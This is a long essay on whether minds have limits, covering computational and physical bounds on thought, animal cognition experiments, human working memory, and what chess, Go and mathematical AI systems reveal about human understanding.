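Some problems have a method of solution that no mind could finish. Suppose a host is deciding which of 400 people to invite to a party. Many of them have made requests, such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol", and he wants a guest list that satisfies every request. He could try every possible list, but each person is either invited or not, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ lists, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far, given its energy and age. Even if each of those operations had checked a whole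 guest list, the universe would probably not have checked them all.

Extra speed helps little, because each additional person doubles the number of lists. Someone who tried one list a second for eighty years could try every list for 31 people. A supercomputer that tried 10¹⁸ lists a second could do the same for 84 people in a year. A mind a million times as fast as another can handle only about twenty more people in the same time.

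Good software solves many problems like the host's without trying every list, by ruling out huge numbers of them at once. But nobody has found a method that is always quick, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. This belief is closely related to the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A quantum computer could search the lists in about the square root of the usual number of steps, but that would still be about 10⁶⁰.

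Other problems are known to be this hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the number of steps needed to work out who wins from a given chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the method. On a large enough board, no mind could be sure of finding the answer.

This limit is on finding an answer, since the host understands what he is looking for and could check a suitable list in an afternoon if a friend gave him one. Still, failing to find an answer in time can have lasting consequences. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, points out that people may need to solve some problems to preserve the conditions in which they can solve others.

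### What a kilogram and a half of matter can do

Physics limits how much a mind can store. A memory of *b* bits can be in 2*ᵇ* different states, so anything that limits the number of states also limits the memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most this many bits:

*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

Here *c* is the speed of light, 3 × 10⁸ metres a second, and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The energy includes matter's rest energy, *mc*², which is 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules for a 1.5-kilogram brain. If the brain fits within a sphere of radius 6.7 centimetres, it can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

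Rolf Landauer discovered that erasing information releases a minimum amount of energy. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the laws of physics don't allow information to disappear. When a computer erases a bit, the information passes into something else, such as the random motion of molecules, which we feel as heat. Erasing a bit at absolute temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

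Lloyd also gives a limit on speed. Quantum theory sets a minimum time for a system with a given energy to change from one distinguishable state to another, so a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. For one kilogram of matter, this is about 5 × 10⁵⁰.

The table compares these limits with rough figures for the human brain. The brain figures are based on the assumptions that it performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as before, that each operation erases one bit, and that each of its 10¹⁵ connections stores ten bits.

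| | Physical limit | Human brain, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in memory | 2.6 × 10⁴² | 10¹⁶ |
| Bits erased a second on 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Operations a second | 5 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram | 10¹⁷ for the whole brain |

Even if the figures for the brain are a thousand times too low, the brain is still below all three limits. It comes closest to Landauer's, but that limit is the easiest to avoid. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any computation without erasing anything, though in practice it would still have to erase its errors.

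No mind is likely to get near the limit on speed. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer working at that limit would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Removing its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power of the sun. More realistically, a kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

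These figures are strong evidence against Kelly's suggestion that humans may already be at the limit of intelligence, at least in memory and speed. But they don't imply that a better mind could solve every kind of problem much better than we can. Working at full speed for a year, Lloyd's kilogram could try every guest list for only 193 people, while a supercomputer can already do so for 84.

A large, fast mind would also have trouble following a single train of thought. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, each bit could change about ten billion times while light crossed the machine, so most of its parts would have to work independently. A smaller computer would have shorter delays but less memory. At the extreme, a one-kilogram black hole could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, not much more than the estimate for the brain, and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

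Physics also limits what evidence any mind can collect. To study smaller distances, physicists must collide particles at higher energies. According to Luminet, accelerators have reached about 10⁻¹⁸ centimetres, but some theories of gravity make predictions about distances of 10⁻³³ centimetres. Hossenfelder says that testing them directly would take a collider the size of the Milky Way. Yet people have already thought of these theories, which Luminet compares with the atomic theory of Democritus, which had no experimental support for more than two thousand years.

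The physical limits are only as reliable as the theories behind them. Hossenfelder stresses that no proof is better than its assumptions and that nobody can verify that a physical theory describes the world exactly. The proof about Checker doesn't depend on physics, but applying it to brains does, because that assumes a computer could imitate a brain.

### Why a finite mind has finitely many thoughts

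If Bekenstein's bound is correct, a mind of fixed size has only finitely many states. If it also receives no information from outside, and each state determines the next, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same thoughts forever. A mind with three bits of memory has eight states, so it must repeat one by its ninth step. A brain-sized mind could have up to 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴² states, and would take far longer than a human lifetime to run out of new ones.

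Outside information could keep a material mind from looping, but the mind would still have only finitely many states in which to represent things. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so it couldn't have a separate thought about each one. Notation makes some enormous numbers easy to think about, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, but there are too few short descriptions for most enormous numbers to have one.

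If a mind must be in different states to think of different numbers, then every material mind of fixed size has thoughts it cannot think. But the only thoughts we can be sure it cannot think are those too long for it, such as a number with more digits than its memory can hold. McGinn thinks something other than a shortage of memory keeps us from understanding consciousness.

No thought is permanently too long for a mind that can keep adding memory, although some thoughts will be too long for it at any given time. A thought that takes a trillion bits becomes possible once the mind has a trillion bits to spare. Any fixed list of the thoughts such a mind can have will therefore eventually be incomplete. This is why Deutsch can accept that brains are finite, provided that technology can always supply more memory and speed. But more memory doesn't guarantee that a mind will eventually have every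 thought, because its basic concepts might be unable to express some of them, as Fodor feared.

### Whether a mind could grow forever

Whether memory can keep growing depends on the future of the universe. In the simple model Lloyd uses for most of the universe's history, the number of operations the universe can have performed is proportional to the square of its age. If that continued, the number would grow without limit.

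If the universe instead collapsed in a "big crunch", it would become hotter and denser, and computers could in principle run faster and faster. Lloyd calculates that they could still perform only finitely many operations before the end. Their rate would be proportional to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time left. This rate becomes infinite as *t* approaches zero, but the total number of operations in the last second is just twice what a computer would perform in a second at the starting rate. For an infinite total, the rate would have to grow at least as fast as 1/*t*.

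Since 1998 astronomers have had good evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If it approaches a steady exponential rate, nothing beyond a certain horizon will ever be able to reach us. Lloyd, discussing exponential expansion in the very early universe, says the number of bits inside such a horizon can't exceed its area divided by the square of the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At the rate the universe now seems to be approaching, the limit is roughly 10¹²² bits, so no mind inside the horizon could ever have more memory than that.

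A mind might also run out of energy. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life in an expanding universe could think forever on a finite supply of energy if it thought more and more slowly as the universe cooled. Landauer's formula suggests how this could work. Each time the temperature halves, so does the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing one bit at each stage would therefore take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on units of energy, which never add up to more than 2. But a universe that expands exponentially stays above a fixed minimum temperature, because its horizon gives off faint radiation. Every erasure would then need at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply would allow only finitely many.

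If this picture is right, Deutsch's claim that understanding can always improve is not literally true, because even a mind that used everything within its horizon would eventually run out of new states. This would not be cognitive closure, since the limit would come from the universe rather than the mind. But the picture may be wrong. Some galaxy surveys since 2024 have found hints that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening, and if it eventually stopped, there might be no such horizon.

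## Whether human thinking differs in kind from that of other animals

Physics allows for minds far more powerful than the human brain, but we can't tell from physics whether such minds would have new kinds of thought or only think faster. We can look for clues by comparing humans with other animals. Either we differ from chimpanzees only in degree, which suggests that further steps are possible, or our ancestors crossed a threshold into general thought, as Deutsch believes, which suggests that there is no further threshold.

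Even if human thinking differs in kind from that of other animals, it may not be the maximum, because a species that has crossed one threshold may have another ahead of it. Nor does a difference of degree show that greater minds are possible, since the scale may have a top. Our thoughts may also differ in kind from a chimpanzee's even if our abilities differ only by small amounts. If an idea requires a thinker to relate four things at once, for example, an animal that can relate only three will never have it, however long it lives.

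### Counting neurons

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues broke down four human brains into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted samples. They estimated an average of about 86 billion neurons per brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and suggests that our superior abilities may simply reflect the larger number.

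The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than is often assumed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that all four brains came from men and that their counts varied, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With only four brains, the 95 per cent range for the true average is 86 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 billion, or about 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains gives 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original figure. The dispute makes little difference here, because even 61 billion is about twice the figure for a gorilla.

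It is harder to infer the quality of thought from the number of neurons. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex. The human cortex has about 16 billion, so perhaps only cortical neurons matter. But *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. If people with such different numbers can all learn algebra, the number alone doesn't explain why humans can learn it.

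Whales are another difficulty because, by some counts, a pilot whale has more cortical neurons than a human, though researchers dispute these counts. Wolpert asks whether some whales might even understand as much science as we do but lack the bodies to use it. He takes our transformation of the planet as evidence that no other species has both the understanding and the means to apply it. This doesn't settle whether whales lack the understanding or only the means.

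The neuron counts fit a difference of degree very well, but they don't rule out a threshold. A primate brain might have needed to reach a certain size before it could run a new kind of program. Deutsch thinks the program matters most, and nobody can tell from a neuron count what program a brain runs.

### Remembering numerals at a glance

One young chimpanzee has beaten university students at a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes how six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered places and turned into white squares after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts, and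 210 milliseconds is too short for the eyes to explore the screen.

Inoue and Matsuzawa gave this test to the best-performing mother, Ai, to her son Ayumu, and to nine students. Ai and the students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did about equally well at every duration. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79 per cent of the time, far more often than any of the students.

However, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student had only one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people became as accurate as Ayumu after practising. With enough practice, other students have done better than he did. Roberts and Quillinan say in *The Chimp Challenge* that chimpanzees can remember nine numerals at the same speed. If that is right, the fact that people can match Ayumu on five numerals doesn't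 settle which species is better. The psychologist Elizabeth Brannon, quoted in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, thought the results showed "a major qualitative similarity" between the species.

A different test supports the same conclusion. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes chimpanzees that searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already chosen. The best performers remembered at least four, and one remembered more than seven. If chimpanzees can keep about as many things in mind as we can, the size of this memory doesn't explain why only humans do physics. But remembering which four boxes are empty is much easier than working out how four things affect one another.

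### Brackets inside brackets

In the sentence "The cat the dog chased ran", a clause about the dog sits inside a clause about the cat. Linguists call this centre-embedding, a form of recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same kind. A person who can apply a rule to its own results can produce endlessly many sentences from a few words, so recursion is a natural candidate for a threshold between human and animal thinking. Chomsky and others proposed in 2002 that recursion is what sets human language apart from animal communication.

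Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, tested for this ability without using language. Subjects learned to touch four brackets, placed randomly on a touchscreen, in the orders { ( ) } and { [ ] }. The researchers then showed them the two inner pairs together for the first time and rewarded any order. A subject who had learned the nested pattern would produce ( [ ] ) or [ ( ) ]. One who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets late would produce crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones.

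In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with two carrion crows. The table combines the results of both studies, and the numbers of people and monkeys come from Science News' *Monkeys may share a key grammar-related skill with humans*. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so touching the brackets at random would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time.

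| Subjects | Number | Nested orders | Crossed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. adults | 10 | 93% | 7% at most |
| Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, without schooling in reading or mathematics | 37 | 63% | 22% |
| U.S. preschool children | 50 | 43% | 17% |
| Crows | 2 | 38% | 18% |
| Rhesus monkeys, first test | 3 | 26% | 28% |
| Rhesus monkeys, after two more training lists | 3 | 25% | 10% |

The monkeys began with the simpler strategy and did better after more training. Two of the three then clearly preferred nested orders, and one of them, Beyoncé, also preferred them with brackets she had never seen. Jessica Cantlon, who worked on the study, told Carnegie Mellon University that humans think this way spontaneously and that other primates can learn to do it to some degree.

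An animal could produce a nested order without understanding the pattern. Suppose it remembers that opening brackets come first and that ] always came straight after [ in training. After touching ( and [, it will touch ] next, which leaves only ). To make this strategy harder to use, Liao and colleagues trained the crows on lists of three pairs and then mixed the pairs up. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders are nested, yet the crows produced nested orders 43 per cent of the time. In some of the mixtures, none of the opening brackets had come straight before its partner in training, so the strategy would not have worked. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that two crows are too few to establish what crows in general can do, but the results show that the ability is possible in a bird.

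People may not have any special machinery for nesting either. Computer scientists usually produce nested sequences with a stack, a form of memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, asked adults to touch a set of blue shapes and then the matching red shapes in reverse order. With a stack, each red shape should have taken about equally long, but people got faster as they went on, as if they were running through the list from the start each time to find the next shape they needed. They also found reversing the order harder than repeating it, and some never fully mastered it.

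But some adults who had practised with two pairs extended the pattern to three pairs and then to four. We don't know if the crows could have done the same, because they were trained separately on three pairs before their longer test. For monkeys, the evidence is only suggestive and comes from a single animal. Extending the pattern matters more than the percentages in the table, because an animal that has learned to nest two pairs may have learned only one pattern, while one that can go on to any depth its memory allows has learned something general. Even a general rule for brackets is much less than a general ability to explain, and Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey doubt that their results apply directly to natural language.

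### Relations between relations

Darwin thought humans differed mentally from the higher animals only in degree. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that he was wrong. On their view, many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one thing being larger than another, but only humans can reason about relations apart from how the things look. For example, we can see that a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, although a key doesn't look like a tin opener. They thought this one difference explained our abilities in language, in reasoning about hidden causes, and in understanding other minds.

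A common test shows an animal a sample of two identical pictures, AA, and lets it choose between BB and CD. Neither option shares a picture with the sample, so to choose BB the animal apparently must notice that the pictures within each pair have the same relation to each other. Some chimpanzees and baboons pass. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows had also passed, after training only on simpler tasks in which they matched things by colour, shape or number.

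Penn and his colleagues had a simpler explanation for such results. An animal could compare how much variety each display contains. One measure of variety is the entropy −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the fraction of the display made up of the *i*-th kind of picture. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 4. A pair has an entropy of 0 if its pictures are identical and 1 if they differ. An animal that matched displays by variety would choose BB without any idea of sameness. Baboons and pigeons find such tasks harder with fewer pictures, as one would expect if they used variety, because the displays then differ less in entropy. The crows succeeded with pairs, but variety could still have guided them.

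The better test is an analogy like the one with the key, where the things share nothing relevant except their roles. In 1981, the chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned to use plastic tokens as words, seemed to solve such problems. Penn and his colleagues were not convinced, because the result came from one unusual animal. So the evidence for a gap in reasoning about relations is fairly good, but it consists mostly of animals failing tests, and they may have failed because the tests suited humans better.

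Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) propose a related threshold in *Symbols and mental programs*. They suggest that people have several inner languages, for subjects such as mathematics, music and shape, in which a few symbols combine into longer and longer "mental programs". Martins et al. (2025) likewise describe recursion as a mechanism that people use in many areas, not only grammar. In the experiments reported in *The language of geometry*, people watched a dot move around the corners of an octagon and predicted where it would go next. Adults and preschool children used symmetry and rotation, and combined these simple rules into more complicated ones. So did adults of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with few words for numbers and shapes.

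Recent work with animals has made this boundary less clear. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues found that people were much quicker to spot an odd shape among squares than among irregular quadrilaterals, while baboons showed no such difference. But in 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues found that regularity did help two crows. The crows may have nothing like a mental program for a square, so doing better with regular shapes no longer seems to be a sign of one.

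Deutsch would look for a threshold in the ability to guess and to criticise one's guesses. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in 2025 that chimpanzees searching for hidden food changed their minds when they got stronger evidence for a different container. They also gave less weight to a clue when they had seen a reason to distrust it. This looks like rudimentary criticism, and it counts against the view that animals never assess their beliefs. Deutsch could reply that the researchers supplied the possible answers, so the chimpanzees had no explanation to invent.

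### Exact numbers

Ai, a chimpanzee, had years of training with numerals and could use them to label groups of things. Tomonaga and Matsuzawa studied how she named the number of dots on a screen. She was fast and accurate up to four or five. Beyond that, she took longer and made more mistakes as the number grew, and the pattern of her responses suggested that she was estimating instead of counting. The children Carey describes, by contrast, eventually understand how the whole list of number words works.

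The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers, and they also estimate. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that Pirahã adults could lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread in front of them, but made mistakes when the spools were hidden and they had to remember the number. So keeping exactly seven in mind depends on learned symbols, and a human brain without them does something much like what Ai does.

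This makes the threshold look partly cultural, but not entirely. A Pirahã child who learned Portuguese could learn to count like anyone else. The chimpanzee Ai had the symbols and excellent teachers, but apparently never saw that the list of numerals could go on. The relevant difference between the species is what each can learn to do with symbols, and testing people who have never had any can't measure that.

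### How many things a person can relate at once

Even if human thinking has crossed a threshold that other animals' thinking has not, it still has fixed limits. The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed many experiments in 2001 and concluded that people can hold only about four items in working memory. The older estimate of seven was higher because it included help from silently repeating or grouping the items. For example, when coloured squares flash on a screen, people can reliably tell whether one has changed colour if there are up to about four squares, but they begin to fail when there are more.

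In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 8 out of 10 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 6 and frozen carrot cake 5. Freshness adds three points to chocolate cake and only one to carrot cake. This two-point difference is an interaction between two variables, freshness and flavour. If the difference is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. Nobody can find such an interaction by considering the variables one at a time, because it depends on how they combine.

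Halford and colleagues showed graphs of made-up data like these to academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting such graphs, and asked them to complete sentences describing the interaction. The participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Some said afterwards that they had lost track. They could see the graphs the whole time, so forgetting the data doesn't explain their failure, though a graph with 32 values is also harder to read than one with eight.

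The same people could have solved the problem with a pencil. Five variables with two values each give 2⁵, or 32, average ratings. They could subtract these in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number remained. This takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions, and they would never have to consider more than two numbers at once. Each difference is a chunk, a single item that stands for several others.

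While several things form one chunk, a person can't see how they relate to one another, a drawback that Halford and two other colleagues had described in 1998. A driver can think of speed as one thing and compare it with the speed limit. But to see what happens to her speed if she covers the same distance in half the time, she has to unpack it into distance and time again. Similarly, the person with the pencil gets the right number but may never see how the five variables fit together.

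Chunks also take a long time to build and work only for what one has practised. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student, a keen runner, who increased the number of digits he could remember from seven to 79 over more than 200 hours of practice. He mostly grouped them as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the record for a mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six.

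Some truths that we could reach only by calculating them in parts might be obvious to a mind that could relate ten things at once. This is the clearest case for a further step on the scale. But we might still have what Vlerick and Boudry call representational access to those truths, without psychological grasp of them. McGinn's argument requires truths that nobody can break into parts this way, and Halford's experiment gives no example.

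### Why a foraging brain can do mathematics

In 1869, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that it could not by itself explain the human brain. The people he had lived among in the Amazon and South-East Asia had brains about as large as those of European scholars, but he thought their way of life required a brain only slightly better than an ape's. Natural selection can't adapt an organ for uses thousands of years in the future, so Wallace concluded, to Darwin's dismay, that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

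Wolpert raises the same puzzle without invoking a higher intelligence, and suggests that human ability jumped substantially about 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists disagree about whether this jump happened. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that many of its supposed signs, such as long-distance trade and the use of pigments, appeared in Africa much earlier and at different times, as one would expect if people had built up their skills gradually.

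One answer is that mathematics is a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else. Wolpert mentions the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who called such by-products spandrels, after the spaces left over when a builder puts a dome on arches. Dehaene suggests that tree-like structures may have first appeared in brain circuits for space or geometry, and that our ancestors may later have used them for language and conscious report. If so, the by-products needn't cover everything, and we have to consider case by case what people can understand, as McGinn concedes. We might be able to understand particles but not consciousness because our spatial circuits happened to suit only the first.

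Pinker denies that foraging was a narrow task. In a 2010 paper he argued that our ancestors lived in a "cognitive niche", a term he took from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences over many generations, but people can work out how to overcome them within a lifetime, using traps, poisons and cooking. They do this by reasoning about causes, and they share what they learn through language. San hunters in southern Africa infer from a few tracks what an animal was doing and where it has probably gone, and they debate the evidence. Pinker adds that people extend ideas about space and force to other subjects, as when they say that prices rise or that an argument has force.

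If Pinker is right, Wallace badly underestimated how much thinking a forager does, and the argument from narrow ancestral tasks has a false premise. But the niche rewarded reasoning about things people could affect, such as animals, plants, tools and one another, and might have left us with poor ideas about anything very different. Pinker accepts this, since he suspects that problems such as free will don't suit our kind of mind.

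The third answer is that no brain does advanced mathematics by itself. Wolpert describes a feedback loop in which people use language and tools to think better, then use their better thinking to improve the language and tools. The Pirahã results support this, because they suggest that even thinking about exact numbers above about four depends on symbols that earlier people invented. On this account, natural selection only had to produce a brain that could learn from others and sometimes improve on what it learned. This answer is close to Deutsch's account of copying, though one can accept it without believing that such a brain can explain everything.

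Culture weakens the argument from narrow tasks more than the by-product answer does, because what people can think now depends on thousands of years of invention as well as on the brain they started with. But individual minds still have to grasp each new idea, and they can relate only about four things at once, so people have to group an idea's parts into chunks, as they have managed to do in mathematics so far. Ai's difficulty with numerals also shows that access to a culture isn't enough, so the culture answer still needs an account of what human brains have that hers lacked. Pinker's niche could help explain the difference, since people who lived by working out hidden causes and telling each other about them would have had an early use for symbols.

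## What machines that outdo people show, and which tests could decide

Machines now beat people at chess and prove theorems that people couldn't. So we can ask whether any machine has ideas that we could not learn, just as the chimpanzee Ai could not learn to count.

A pocket calculator does long division better than people do, which shows that the unaided brain is not the maximum for that task. It doesn't show that anything is closed to us, since anyone who can divide understands the calculator's answers. Sometimes people can check that a machine's result is right without seeing why it holds, but that gap in their understanding may not last. A result would be evidence of closure only if people still failed to grasp it after good teaching, with plenty of time and whatever tools they wanted. Games and mathematics have so far produced no clear case of this, though hardly anyone has looked for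 one.

### Teaching chess champions

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. It soon played better than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched for human chess concepts in the numbers the program computes as it evaluates a position, and found many close matches. So a system with a very different history from ours can arrive at some of our concepts, at least in a game with a few simple rules.

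Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for chess concepts that human players lack. They compared AlphaZero's internal numbers along the line of play it rated best with those along lines it rejected, and looked for a simple pattern that was stronger throughout the best line. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games.

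Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
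| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The plan surprised a world champion, but it can be explained in terms any club player knows.

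The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the champions may have learned to look for surprising moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. Scores rose for only eight of the thirteen concepts, and a player can match AlphaZero's move without knowing why it is good.

The researchers' method of choosing concepts matters more for the question of closure. They tested whether a weaker program could learn each concept, and this removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Some of those may have been useless, but the test would probably also have removed any concept too strange to teach. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), claims that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is more than the evidence supports. The experiment suggests that champions can learn some of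 the concepts that AlphaZero has and they lack.

It also shows how much easier learning can be than discovery. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker program handled a concept as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. If people are similar, our failure to discover an idea for centuries is only weak evidence that we couldn't learn it from a teacher.

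Some perfect chess is much harder to follow. Computers have calculated the best play for every position with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In one of these positions the winner needs 549 moves, and no grandmaster can explain the purpose of long stretches of them. The moves may have no purpose beyond reaching mate as soon as possible, and perhaps nothing shorter than the calculation explains why they do. If so, a mind that could hold more of the calculation at once would win more easily, but it would not have an explanation that we lack.

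### Go players before and after AlphaGo

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. In the second game, its move 37 astonished Lee and the commentators. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how human play had changed since then, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a later program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

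Some of the improvement must be copying, since professionals can memorise a program's openings. But copying alone wouldn't help them find better moves once a game left those openings, as Go games soon do. The study makes it likely that professionals also learned something general, though they haven't learned everything, since they still lose to the programs.

Programs that outplay people also have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that no champion could normally beat. Tony Wang and colleagues had trained a second program to find the first one's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned the method from the second program's games. He slowly surrounded a large group of stones while making threats elsewhere, and his opponent failed to react in time. He thought a human would have noticed the danger easily. So even at a single game, a player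 who is far stronger by the usual measure may miss something a weaker one can see.

### A proof with too many cases

Mathematicians had to decide whether they understood a computer's work long before machines could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe wrongly thought he had proved this in 1879. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one. They then used a computer to show that one could replace any of these arrangements with something smaller, and turn a four-colouring of the resulting map into a four-colouring of the original. The resulting map must have a four-colouring because it is smaller than the smallest map without one, so the original has one too, which is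 a contradiction.

People devised this strategy and can follow it, but they leave the cases to the machine. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements. The border of each has up to 199,291 colourings to consider, which makes at most about 126 million in all. Checking one a minute without sleep, one person would need up to 240 years, and a thousand people would need up to about three months.

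In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, the physicist Ruelle (2022) says that checking a long computer proof step by step is not the same as understanding it as a whole. He thinks people understand the statement of the four-colour theorem but not its proof. This is fair if understanding a proof means holding all of it in mind at once. But the part nobody can hold in mind is a large number of similar cases, and going through them would add no new idea. The proof shows people that the theorem is true without giving them a satisfying reason, and it provides no evidence that another kind of mind would have a better one.

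### Machine mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems used to test AI systems. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of the hardest ones. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no system had solved before. Mathematicians wrote the problems and already knew the answers, so the score is evidence of what machines can do, but the test could not have revealed anything beyond human understanding.

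Machines have since moved on to questions that nobody had answered. Liu (2026), a mathematician at Stanford, lists the main results up to November 2026 in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In two cases, people quickly came to understand what the machine had done. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its construction used algebraic number theory, which surprised many specialists, but nine mathematicians checked the argument and published an explanation.

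In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture implies that if a map given by polynomials stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, it never sends two points to the same place. One such map and two points that it sends to the same place are enough to refute the conjecture, so checking the answer takes ordinary algebra. Other people confirmed the counterexample within a day, and the mathematician Terence Tao explained it.

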